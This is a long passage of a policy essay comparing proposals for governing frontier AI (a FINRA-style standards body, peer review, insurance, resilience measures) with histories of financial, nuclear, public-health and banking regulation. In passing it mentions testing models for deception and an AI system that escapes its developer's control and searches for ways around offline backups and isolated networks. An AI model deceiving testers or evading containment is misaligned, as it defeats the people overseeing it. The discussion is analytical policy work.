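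Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has complained for years about brokers who repeatedly break the rules (see, for example, InvestmentNews' *Better Markets blasts Finra's proposal to strengthen supervision of high-risk brokers*). A 2019 study of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015, by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, provides good evidence for this complaint. About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and they were several times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who lost their jobs found work in the industry within a year.

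FINRA deserves some credit, since the economists got their data from its public database of brokers' records, and nobody knows how brokers would behave without FINRA. But its response to a review of its enforcement program is unlikely to satisfy the critics, because it stressed education and outreach to deal with risks before punishment becomes necessary (FINRA, 2026). That approach is reasonable for a firm that has misunderstood a rule, but not for a broker who has cheated several customers.

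### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body for AI modelled on FINRA. Hassabis was then running Google DeepMind and has since become its chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The AI industry would provide most of the body's funding, the federal government would oversee it, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

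In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a body that would set benchmarks and classify any model scoring above certain thresholds as frontier. At first, developers would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write some that developers had never seen, so that they couldn't train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

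Defining frontier models by what they can do avoids the problem with S.B. 1047's cost threshold. Hassabis's plan also covers foreign and open-weight models in principle, but TechCentral notes that he did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

The plan was popular with people who rarely agree. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has usually opposed regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version under the SEC. One attraction was predictability, because a company that had passed a published test could hope to avoid a repeat of June, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. But the plan offered companies no firm protection, because it would not repeal the export-control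 powers the government had used.

Thomas, who had suggested a FINRA for AI in April, argues that a private body can hire good AI engineers, who cost about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. It can also change its rules faster than an agency can. Thomas expects developers to support enforcement against their rivals. To keep the industry from writing weak rules, independent governors would outnumber those from the industry, and the supervising agency could write a rule itself if the body failed to produce a good one by a deadline.

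The companies' later plan dropped the federal oversight. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight, because a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Nobody had said what the body could do to a company that broke its rules. In October the White House and several AI companies issued a joint commitment that was also voluntary, according to *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026).

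### Self-regulation without a public agency

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), former Treasury official Graham Steele argues from the history of financial regulation that self-regulation can be only one part of a system for governing AI. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress as well as its own standards, and that it rests on nearly a century of federal securities law. They also quote Better Markets, which finds "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC behind it, and expects an AI equivalent without a government agency behind it to be weaker still.

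Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) until 2025, objects to the whole approach. She compares it with Meta's attempts to govern itself from about 2018, which seemed designed to keep the government away while the company concealed evidence that its products were harming children. Khan would apply existing liability and consumer protection laws at once, and have Congress consider mandatory tests, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies. She accuses Amodei of wanting companies to police themselves, which is a little unfair because Amodei has also asked for a government agency that can block models. The criticism applies much better to the September plan.

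Supporters of self-regulation sometimes say openly that it keeps governments away. City Journal quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who argues that the threat of outside regulation diminishes when an industry adopts rules that work. This is fine if the rules work, but a government that has stepped back may find it hard to tell whether they do.

Steele and Khan seem right to doubt a self-regulatory body with no government agency behind it. FINRA can discipline brokers because a broker who leaves can't easily stay in business, whereas a frontier developer could leave a voluntary authority and keep selling its model. Tom Wheeler, a former telecommunications regulator quoted by TechCentral, says voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepts a voluntary start for practical reasons but wants a definite plan for making participation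 compulsory. In his essay, Hassabis says only that this "could quickly follow".

The small number of members is another problem, which federal oversight would only partly solve. FINRA can expel one of its 3,200 firms without much effect on its budget or on the stock market. A frontier AI body might have half a dozen important members, each paying a large share of its costs. Thomas proposes charging the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. That would make the body less dependent on any one developer, though some of the largest computing providers, such as Google, also build frontier models.

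Small groups of competitors also tend to get into trouble with antitrust law, especially if they agree to slow down. *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats this as the main legal limit on AI self-regulation. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption, but FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" and warned that it could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The Hydrolevel case suggests Ferguson's concern is reasonable. A committee of leading developers could honestly believe a newcomer's model was unsafe and still have a commercial reason to say so.

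### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams that include engineers from other companies to each plant about every two years. They watch the staff at work, interview them and grade the plant. The grades are secret, but chief executives hear how their plants compare with everyone else's, and the industry's own insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

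The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident anywhere could have closed plants everywhere. Companies therefore had a reason to press the worst operator to improve. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then pressed the company to change its leadership, and the company's senior executives left. Rees's account suggests that peer pressure was much more effective once a public agency had shut the plant.

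Musk has proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which competing companies would test each other's models before release. Each company has some interest in the others' safety, since a disaster caused by one would probably bring strict laws for all. But most nuclear operators in the 1980s were regional monopolies that lost nothing by teaching each other to run a plant well. AI developers compete for the same customers and would have good reason to hide their best methods from a rival's engineers.

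| Body | Who takes part | Public agency behind it | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Nearly all brokerage firms, by law | SEC | Expulsion from the business |
| INPO | All operators of US nuclear plants, by choice | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A bad grade, higher premiums and pressure from other companies |
| Hassabis's July plan | Volunteers at first, later every frontier model deployed in the US | A federal overseer, not named | None at first, later no US deployment |
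| Companies' September plan | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to begin with | None | Not announced |

### Competing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose using several private regulators instead of one. A government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private firms to achieve it. Each AI company must hire one of these firms and obey its rules. The firms compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government measures their results and revokes the licences of those that fail.

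Companies may choose whichever regulator is easiest on them. Before 2008, banks that assembled mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking outcomes. The government could do this for car accidents, which happen every day. But if the target were a very small yearly chance of an engineered pandemic, a lax regulator and a strict one could have identical records for decades. California's plan to designate private verifiers of AI risk could face the same difficulty.

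### What insurers will cover for AI

An insurer has a better incentive than a hired regulator because it pays when it is wrong. Some companies are trying to repeat Hartford's method for AI. In 2018, Munich Re, the German insurer that has owned Hartford Steam Boiler since 2009, began insuring against poor performance by AI systems. In 2025, the insurer Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that can pay out if a chatbot becomes much less accurate than it was when Armilla assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also launched in 2025, combines a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance.

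Other insurers have been trying to avoid covering AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. By late 2025 OpenAI had reportedly bought cover of up to $300 million, a sixtieth of what Meta agreed to pay in its 2026 settlement over social media.

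The reluctance makes sense, because Hartford's method works best when losses are frequent, independent and limited in size. Frequent losses let an insurer learn what causes them and whether its inspections help. Independent losses are unlikely to hit many customers at once, and limited losses are small enough for the insurer to pay.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 boilers, each with an independent 1 in 500 chance of exploding in a given year. It should expect about 20 explosions a year, and a year with more than 35 would occur less than once in a thousand years. Now suppose it covers 10,000 businesses that all use the same AI model, and there is a 1 in 500 chance each year that a hidden flaw harms all of them at once. The average is still 20 claims a year, but the insurer will usually have none and will eventually have 10,000 in a single year. It can't learn much about the risk from years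 without claims, and the year with 10,000 may bankrupt it.

Many everyday AI losses fall between these extremes. A chatbot that gives a customer the wrong refund causes a small loss, and such mistakes are common enough for an insurer to study. Different businesses also give the same model different instructions and safeguards, so their losses need not all happen at once. Insurers could help prevent such losses, for example by refusing to cover a company that lets an agent make large payments without a human check. They would have to learn quickly, since insurance claims involving one model may be a poor guide to the risks of its replacement a year later.

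Private insurers may be unable to cover the largest potential losses, as happened with nuclear power. In the 1950s they would offer no more than $60 million of liability cover for a reactor, so in 1957 Congress promised another $500 million of public money and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. It later replaced most of the public money with a pool to which every reactor operator must contribute after a serious accident at any plant. A similar pool would give frontier AI developers a financial reason to care about each other's precautions. The nuclear pool, however, could now raise only about $16 billion, roughly a thousandth of Cutler and Summers's estimate of what Covid-19 would cost the United States.

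## Protecting the public instead of controlling the source

Boiler inspectors, drug regulators and insurers all tried to make a dangerous product safer, but cholera had no maker to license or sue. Although public health officials policed some sources of disease, such as filthy slaughterhouses, much of their work made people harder to infect, whatever the source. Some writers on AI want governments to put more effort into similar protection, for example by repairing the software that attackers exploit.

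### Who built the sewers and who paid

In the 1870s Boston's sewers emptied into its harbor, and so did three rivers carrying sewage from towns upstream. Residents of some of the finest streets complained about the stench. The city finished new sewage works in 1884, but it had no power over its neighbors, so Massachusetts set up a sewerage district and made every town in the harbor's watershed join and pay for it. Towns could choose whether to join a similar district for clean water, since a town that kept its old supply mostly harmed itself.

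The state was less strict with manufacturers. An 1878 law banned dumping sewage and waste into rivers and ponds that supplied drinking water, but it exempted three of the most polluted rivers because industry used them heavily.

Alsan and Goldin (2015), in *Watersheds in Child Mortality*, compared towns around Boston as they got sewers and clean water between 1880 and 1920. Terrain, distance from the harbor and surprises such as quicksand largely determined which towns got them first, so the comparison is fairly close to an experiment. Sewers and clean water together explain about a third of the fall in deaths among children under five. Either alone had only a small effect, probably because a child with clean drinking water could still pick up infections from sewage through flies, food or dirty hands.

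Filtered water alone could be enough to protect people from cholera. When cholera reached Stockholm in 1866, about a quarter of the houses had filtered tap water. Death rates in houses with and without it had been almost identical just before the outbreak. *The effect of water filtration on cholera mortality* (Knutsson, 2025) found that after three months, the houses with filtered water had 330 fewer deaths per 100,000 residents, about the city's normal death rate over six or seven weeks. The same houses had no such advantage in earlier years.

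Like Chadwick's drains, the filtered water protected people even if they misunderstood the disease. A pamphlet from Stockholm's physicians advised people to keep their feet warm and dry, drink less liquor and open the windows, but gave no advice about drinking water.

### The dispute over clean water in American cities

*The role of public health improvements in health advances* (2005), by the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller, covers 13 large American cities from 1900 to 1936. The cities began filtering and chlorinating their water in different years, so Cutler and Miller could compare the change in deaths in cities that had acted with the change in cities that had not yet done so. They concluded that clean water explained 43 percent of the fall in total deaths and 74 percent of the fall in infant deaths.

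The economist Claudia Goldin spotted an arithmetical error in these shares. Cutler and Miller had estimated the effect of clean water on total deaths as −0.13 on a logarithmic scale, then divided 0.13 by the overall fall of 30 percent. But a change of −0.13 in the logarithm is a fall of 12.2 percent (1 − e^−0.13), so the share should have been 41 percent. The error was larger for infants, and Cutler and Miller's *Erratum* cut the infant share from 74 to 59 percent.

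Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, then studied 25 cities from 1900 to 1940. Besides clean water, they looked at sewage treatment and rules for clean milk, which some cities had introduced at about the same time. They found that water filtration cut infant deaths by 11 to 12 percent, and that none of the other measures seemed to have contributed.

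A recheck of the original data showed that 79 of the 410 infant death counts were wrong. Some errors were trivial, such as 865 deaths in Milwaukee instead of 856, but others affected nine cities for several years. Correcting them reduced the estimated effect of water filtration on infant deaths by about two-thirds.

The other main problem was the population estimates. For 1910 to 1917, Cutler and Miller had used death rates that the Census Bureau published at the time, when it could only guess how much cities had grown since 1910. The Bureau put Detroit's 1917 population at just over 600,000, but linear interpolation between the 1910 and 1920 censuses gives more than 800,000. This lowers Detroit's death rate that year from 1,894 to 1,405 per 100,000. Using interpolated populations for every year considerably reduced the estimated effect of filtration on total deaths.

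| Estimate | Fall in total deaths from filtration | Fall in infant deaths from filtration |
|---|---|---|
| Cutler and Miller, as published in 2005 | 15% | 35% |
| Same data with copying and coding errors corrected | 12% | 12% |
| Same, with consistent population figures | 8% | No change |
| Anderson and colleagues, 25 cities | 1–2% (not statistically significant) | 11–12% |

In their reply, *Comment on “Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts”* (2020), Cutler and Miller accepted the data errors but still attributed 38 percent of the fall in total deaths to clean water. They thought either way of estimating population was defensible. They also disputed some of the dates. Anderson and colleagues had dated Philadelphia's filtration to 1906, although the plant that supplied most of its water opened in 1909. Cutler and Miller tried all 8,192 combinations of the two teams' dates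 and found that every result fell within their original margin of error. But that margin ran from roughly 2 percent fewer deaths to more than 20 percent fewer.

In *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality* (2019), Anderson, Charles and Rees answered an earlier draft of the reply and called the result for total deaths "extremely fragile". Using more cities, more years and a more standard statistical model, they could attribute only 8 to 14 percent of the fall to filtration. They pointed out that Cutler had recently co-written a paper with a similarly small estimate.

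Anderson and colleagues seem to have the better case on population, because a method that uses the 1920 census should be more accurate than a forecast made before the census. The causes of death also make the larger estimate hard to believe. By Cutler and Miller's own figures, waterborne diseases account for only about 5 of the 41 percentage points, and much of the rest comes from illnesses such as pneumonia and tuberculosis. Bad water may have weakened people who later died of these illnesses, but that indirect effect would have to be large. The two teams now nearly agree on infant deaths.

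Clean water may still have been worth what cities spent on it. Cutler and Miller estimated that it returned $23 for every dollar spent, according to PRB, a population research group. If the effect on deaths was a fifth as large, the return would still have been more than four to one. The smaller estimates also start in 1900, when deaths had been falling for decades and cholera had almost disappeared from American cities.

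### Notification, quarantine and vaccination

People only have to pay for filtered water to be protected by it, but other public health measures required particular people to act. A British law of 1889 required doctors in districts that adopted it to report cases of diseases such as smallpox and cholera. They received two shillings and sixpence for each private patient they reported. New York City required doctors to report tuberculosis from 1897, although many objected that this broke their patients' confidence.

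Compulsory reporting of cases seems to have modestly reduced deaths from tuberculosis of the lungs. *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, an NBER paper by Anderson and colleagues, found this effect in records from more than 500 American towns and cities between 1900 and 1917. It also found that opening a state sanatorium, where patients lived apart from the public, cut these deaths by almost 4 percent. It found little evidence that other measures worked, including bans on spitting and shared drinking cups.

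Quarantine puts most of the burden on the people shut in, which makes it easy to abuse. In 1900, San Francisco officials quarantined Chinatown because of plague, but drew the boundary to leave out buildings with white occupants. A federal court ended the quarantine, partly because it discriminated and partly because confining thousands of people together could spread the disease.

Vaccination is a much smaller burden on each person, but works best when nearly everyone takes part. If one patient would infect *R* others in a population with no immunity, an outbreak shrinks once more than 1 − 1/*R* of people are immune. For a disease with an *R* of 5, a plausible figure for smallpox, that is 80 percent. Someone who refuses the vaccine raises the risk for babies and sick people who can't have it. This gives governments a reason to compel vaccination that they don't have for compelling, say, a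 diet.

### *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*

Smallpox killed 270 people in Boston between 1901 and 1903. A Massachusetts law let local health boards require vaccination when they thought public safety needed it. The board in neighboring Cambridge imposed that requirement in February 1902. The vaccine was free, and an adult who refused it had to pay a $5 fine. Henning Jacobson, a pastor who said a childhood vaccination had made him very ill, refused to be vaccinated or pay the fine.

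In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a compulsory vaccination law by seven to two. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a community may protect itself against an epidemic, and that legislatures, not courts, should choose between competing medical opinions. But the opinion set limits. Courts can strike down a health law that has "no real or substantial relation" to public health or plainly violates constitutional rights. They can also intervene if officials act arbitrarily or go far beyond what safety reasonably requires. The ruling covered adults who were fit to be vaccinated, and left room to protect anyone the vaccine would seriously injure.

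These limits turned out to be weak. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Court cited *Jacobson* to uphold the forced sterilisation of a woman whom Virginia had labelled "feeble-minded". In 2025 a federal appeals court relied on *Jacobson* to uphold a Covid-19 vaccine mandate for school employees in Los Angeles. Reason's *Upholding a Vaccine Mandate, the 9th Circuit Embraces an Alarmingly Broad Definition* (2025) objects that the court's reasoning could justify interference with choices that mainly affect the person making them. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Deny Review of Los Angeles Schools’ Vaccine Mandate* (2026).

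Gostin (2018) proposes a better limit in *Mandatory vaccination*. Governments should use the least restrictive measure that will achieve the goal, but need not settle for a less effective one.

Compulsory protection against AI attacks should be easier to justify than compulsory vaccination, because it would mostly apply to organisations rather than people's bodies. In May 2017, a self-spreading program called WannaCry disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, two months after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used. The Massachusetts law is still a good model for preventing such attacks. A similar law could require organisations to install free fixes for the most dangerous flaws, with a modest fine for refusing and an exemption for equipment that an update might break, such as a hospital scanner. As with smallpox, the case for compulsion is strongest when an unprotected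 computer would help an attack spread to others.

### Repairing software before attackers arrive

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of protection "adaptation", meaning reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which abilities exist and who has them. Society can make a harmful use harder to attempt, stop the attempt from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. For example, a company could protect itself against AI-written emails designed to steal passwords by hiding its staff's addresses, training staff to recognise such messages, and keeping its most sensitive files where one stolen password can't open them.

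The largest recent example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. It let about 50 partners use a model called Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, and that verifying and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them. Anthropic had told the maintainers of open-source software about 1,596 flaws by then, but the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counted only 97 confirmed repairs. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Some delay was inevitable, since the project was only weeks old and volunteers maintain much open-source software.

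Finding a flaw can even help attackers if users are slow to fix it. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that an AI agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were using it within four days of its public disclosure. Industry reports cited by The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* suggest that attackers took about seven days on average to exploit a flaw in 2025, down from 63 in 2018. Meanwhile, the median time organisations took to finish installing fixes rose from 32 days to 43.

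Attackers use very few of the flaws that become public. Google's researchers saw attacks on only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security. An organisation can therefore avoid much of the danger by first repairing the flaws most likely to be attacked. But attackers exploited about 18 flaws a month in that period, up from about 11 a month in 2025, so defenders were not clearly winning. These figures also don't measure how many attacks the repairs prevented.

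### Screening DNA orders and stopping fraud

Someone who used AI to design a dangerous virus would still have to make it, and would probably order some of the DNA from a company. Many of these companies compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whichever AI model the customer used.

Tests of this screening have had mixed results. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft used AI to redesign toxic proteins so that their DNA looked unfamiliar, and found that screening programs missed many of them. Updated programs caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work, though the team tested this only on computers. A determined buyer could still look for a supplier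 that doesn't screen, so screening, like vaccination, needs to be nearly universal. A 2024 US policy would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

Fraud defences can also work without anyone identifying the model. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated copies of colleagues. Requiring staff to confirm large payments by calling a number already on file would probably have stopped the fraud.

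Britain has given banks a financial reason to adopt such checks. Since October 2024, they have generally had to refund up to £85,000 to customers whom criminals trick into sending money, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. According to the trade body UK Finance, the number of these frauds fell 8 percent from a year earlier in the first half of 2025, but the amount stolen rose 12 percent. It is hard to tell from these figures whether the rule reduced fraud, but it did move much of the loss from customers to banks.

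The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, found little evidence on how well measures to protect the public work against harms from AI. It defines resilience as a society's ability to resist shocks, keep functioning during them, recover and adapt.

### Why open weights favor resilience

Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling developers will become harder as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, by one estimate, and two years later another company offered similar performance for a tenth of that. A government that wanted to control every model with a given ability would have to watch more and more developers, and eventually perhaps private citizens.

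The argument is stronger for open weights, because developers lose control of the published copies. DNA suppliers that screen orders and banks that delay suspicious payments still provide some protection. Resilience also doesn't require blocking useful work. A filter that stops a model from discussing viruses may obstruct a student or a vaccine researcher, whereas DNA screening affects only people who place suspicious orders. Much of the protection also helps against natural epidemics and ordinary criminals.

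This case is convincing for attacks that need something besides the model, such as a DNA supplier, a bank or a software flaw. It is weaker when the attacker needs only the model and an audience, as with political propaganda. This approach also shifts the work and expense of protection from developers to hospitals, banks and volunteer programmers. Massachusetts made upstream towns pay for sewers because their sewage reached Boston, and a government could similarly charge frontier developers for repairs to software that their models make easier to attack.

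Controlling developers is still useful when society is resilient. Glasswing's partners could look for flaws before attackers had comparable tools only because Anthropic controlled access to its model. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers could have started searching the same day.

### A threat that keeps changing

Boston's commission recommended a regional drainage system in 1876, and engineers were still connecting towns decades later. The sewers were useful when they opened because the diseases still spread the same way. But AI attackers can change their methods within days. In October 2026, someone tried to exploit newly discovered flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, four days before the official fix came out.

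Influenza vaccination is a closer parallel than waterworks because the virus changes constantly. Laboratories around the world track it, and scientists choose new strains for the vaccine every year. Software patching and the lists that DNA suppliers use to screen orders need a similar permanent system.

Some software defences, however, are more like sewers because they remove a whole class of problems at once. Many serious flaws come from mistakes in how a program uses a computer's memory, and some programming languages prevent most of these mistakes. The US military's research agency, DARPA, is paying for tools that translate old code into one of these languages. In Google's Android system, memory errors fell from 76 percent of security flaws in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, after programmers began writing most new code in safer languages. A change that takes about five years is fast for public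 works but slow compared with the pace of AI development.

For the worst harms, there may be no adequate defence of this kind. Even though Covid-19 vaccines arrived remarkably quickly, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, nearly two million people had already died by official counts. Stockpiles of masks and better ventilation could slow an engineered virus, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. It would be even harder to defend against an AI system that had escaped its developer's control. Offline backups and isolated networks might contain it for a while, but unlike cholera bacteria in water passing through a sand filter, it could search for ways around them.

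## National rules and local rules

Massachusetts could make the towns upstream of Boston pay for sewers because the sewage and the people it harmed were in the same state. Regulating is much harder for a government that has authority over only the source of a harm or only the people harmed. Steamboats travelled between states, lenders began lending across state lines by mail, and AI models cross national borders. People therefore argued about which government should act and about preemption, in which national law displaces state or local law.

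### Why Congress regulated the rivers

Cities and states tried to regulate steam boilers before Congress did. In 1817 a panel appointed by Philadelphia's councils recommended boiler tests and two safety valves, one of them locked. The councils thought the problem needed a state law, but the legislature ignored them, according to Invention & Technology. Congress required the locked valve in 1852.

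Alabama passed a steamboat safety law in 1826, Louisiana in 1834 and Kentucky in 1837. Mashaw describes these laws as ineffective because they either required very little or didn't apply to boats on interstate trips, which made up most of the traffic. In *Halderman v. Beckwith* (1847), a federal court refused to apply Louisiana's rules to a boat running between New Orleans and Pittsburgh. The boat passed through the waters of ten states, each of which could have set different rules.

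Congress had clearer authority. The Constitution lets it regulate commerce among the states, and in *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824) the Supreme Court held that this included navigation. Historians disagree about how controversial it was to use that power to regulate boilers. In 1966 John Burke argued that Americans had welcomed government help for industry but opposed government control of it until steamboat explosions changed their minds. *Gently Down the Stream* similarly treats doubts about whether the Constitution allowed such a law as the most serious obstacle to passing one.

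Mashaw checked Burke's evidence and found it rather weak. Burke wrote that steamboat men had repeatedly told the Treasury's investigators that the government had no right to interfere. In his letter, the Treasury Secretary reported that they wouldn't cooperate but mentioned no such claim. In 1832 a House committee doubted that Congress could dictate how boats were built, but it still proposed a bill requiring a pressure test every three months. The legal scholar David Currie read the period's debates and found that nobody in either chamber questioned whether the steamboat laws were constitutional.

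Mashaw and Currie seem right about the constitutional debate. Opponents of steamboat regulation in 1852 appealed to property rights and individual liberty, which are grounds for objecting to regulation by any government. But Mashaw agrees with Burke that Congress had never before used its commerce power to regulate one industry so closely. In 1874, a Senate committee cited the steamboat laws as a precedent for regulating railroads.

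The Supreme Court extended federal steamboat laws even to a boat that ran only on a river inside Michigan in *The Daniel Ball* (1871), one of the cases in Justia's *Congressional Regulation of Waterways*. The Court held that the laws applied because some of the boat's cargo was on the way to or from other states. By that standard, Congress can regulate almost any commercial AI model, so the current argument is mostly about whether it should stop the states from doing so.

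### Small loans, state by state

Consumer credit began as a local business, because a lender in the 1910s usually had an office near the borrower's job. *Looking Forward by Looking Backward* (Zywicki, 2024) cites one economist's estimate that in 1911 about 35 percent of New York City's employees owed money to an illegal lender. The Russell Sage Foundation wrote a model law to replace these lenders with licensed ones. States that adopted it generally allowed interest of 36 to 48 percent a year, high enough to make small loans profitable. Loan sharks opposed the law because they didn't want competition, and some wealthy people opposed it because they disapproved of workers borrowing at all.

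Legal lending grew quickly under the law, but some illegal lenders survived by staying hidden. Zywicki, usually a critic of credit regulation, considers the law a success, though he overstates its effect in saying that it drove illegal lenders from the market.

States could also learn from each other's mistakes. In 1929 New Jersey cut its maximum interest rate on small loans from 3 percent a month to 1.5 percent. Most licensed lenders stopped making small loans there, and in 1932 the state raised the limit to 2.5 percent. The mistake hurt New Jersey borrowers for three years, but the same limit in a national law would have cut off legal small loans across the country.

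### How *Marquette* let banks export interest rates

State limits on interest rates worked only while a state could apply them to every lender serving its residents. In the 1970s the First National Bank of Omaha, in Nebraska, offered credit cards to people in Minnesota. Nebraska let it charge 18 percent a year on balances under $1,000, while Minnesota's limit was 12 percent. Marquette National Bank of Minneapolis, which had to obey the Minnesota limit, sued to stop its competitor.

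Under a federal law from the 1860s, a national bank (one with a federal charter) may charge the interest rate allowed by the state where it is "located", and the case depended on what that word meant. In 1978 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Omaha bank was located in Nebraska, the state named in its founding documents, even when its customers lived elsewhere, so it could charge Nebraska's rate in Minneapolis. The Court accepted that this might weaken state limits on interest, but said only Congress could change the law.

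Banks soon looked for states with lenient limits on interest rates. Citibank was losing money on credit cards because it paid more interest to borrow money than New York let it charge cardholders. South Dakota abolished its limit in 1980, and Citibank moved its card business there the next year. Delaware also changed its law to attract card companies, and other states relaxed theirs to keep the banks they had. In 1980 Congress gave state-chartered banks the same right as national banks to charge out-of-state customers their home state's rates.

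After *Marquette*, a bank could pick its home state, so in practice the most lenient states decided what cardholders across the country could be charged, even though the ruling had not repealed any state's limit and Congress had not chosen a national one. More people got credit cards as a result, including risky borrowers whom no bank would have accepted at 12 percent. A similar home-state rule for AI would probably be worse than either one federal standard or fifty state laws, because a developer could choose its regulator by moving its headquarters.

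### The federal shield for national banks

The next dispute was over mortgages. In 1999 North Carolina passed the first broad state law against predatory lending, which restricted high-cost loans with features such as large penalties for early repayment. By 2007, 29 states and the District of Columbia had similar laws. Georgia's was especially strict at first, and in 2003 a national bank asked its federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), for an exemption.

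The OCC agreed, and in January 2004 it issued rules that protected national banks from such laws in every state. A state could no longer apply a law that would "obstruct, impair, or condition" a national bank's mortgage lending. The OCC's examples included state limits on loan terms and requirements for extra disclosures. It applied the same protection to mortgage companies that national banks owned, and said that states generally could not examine national banks or enforce these laws against them.

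In place of the state laws, the OCC banned national banks from making loans based mainly on the value of the home, without regard to whether the borrower could repay. This rule was much less detailed than the laws it displaced, and borrowers had to rely on one agency to enforce it.

Independent mortgage companies still had to obey state law, so researchers could compare them with national banks. Lei Ding, Roberto Quercia, Carolina Reid and Alan White studied loans made by both kinds of lender before and after the OCC's rules, in states with and without strong laws. They reported in 2010 that in states with strong laws, fixed-rate refinancing loans from the exempted banks were 41 percent more likely to default than those made before the exemption. The fall in house prices, which hurt recent loans from every lender, must have caused part of that increase. But the comparison with lenders still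 under state law also suggested that preemption had made the banks' loans riskier, a conclusion the team published in a journal in 2012.

In a 2019 paper, the economists Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar found that national banks in states with strong laws began making more loans with early-repayment penalties than national banks elsewhere. Competing lenders that still had to obey state law responded by making more loans with other risky features that those laws mostly hadn't restricted, such as low initial payments that later rose sharply. So preemption seems to have affected even lenders that it didn't exempt.

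An earlier paper by Di Maggio and Kermani measured preemption's effect on whole counties. It compared counties in states with predatory-lending laws by national banks' share of the mortgage market. From 2004 to 2006, preemption increased lending by about 11 percent a year more in the top tenth of counties than in the bottom tenth, and house prices in the top tenth rose about 3 percent a year faster. Borrowers in high-share counties missed fewer payments during the boom but more during the crash.

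These studies have limits. National banks did not choose their counties at random, states with strong lending laws may have differed from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and the results come from one unusual housing boom. The OCC calculated that national banks and their subsidiaries made only about 12 percent of the riskier mortgages issued between 2005 and 2007, so preemption can't have been the main cause of the financial crisis, though it probably made the crisis worse in some places.

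In 2010 Congress narrowed the OCC's power to override state law and ended the special protection for banks' subsidiaries. It also made the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rules a minimum, so states could protect borrowers more strictly.

### Blocking state AI laws without replacing them

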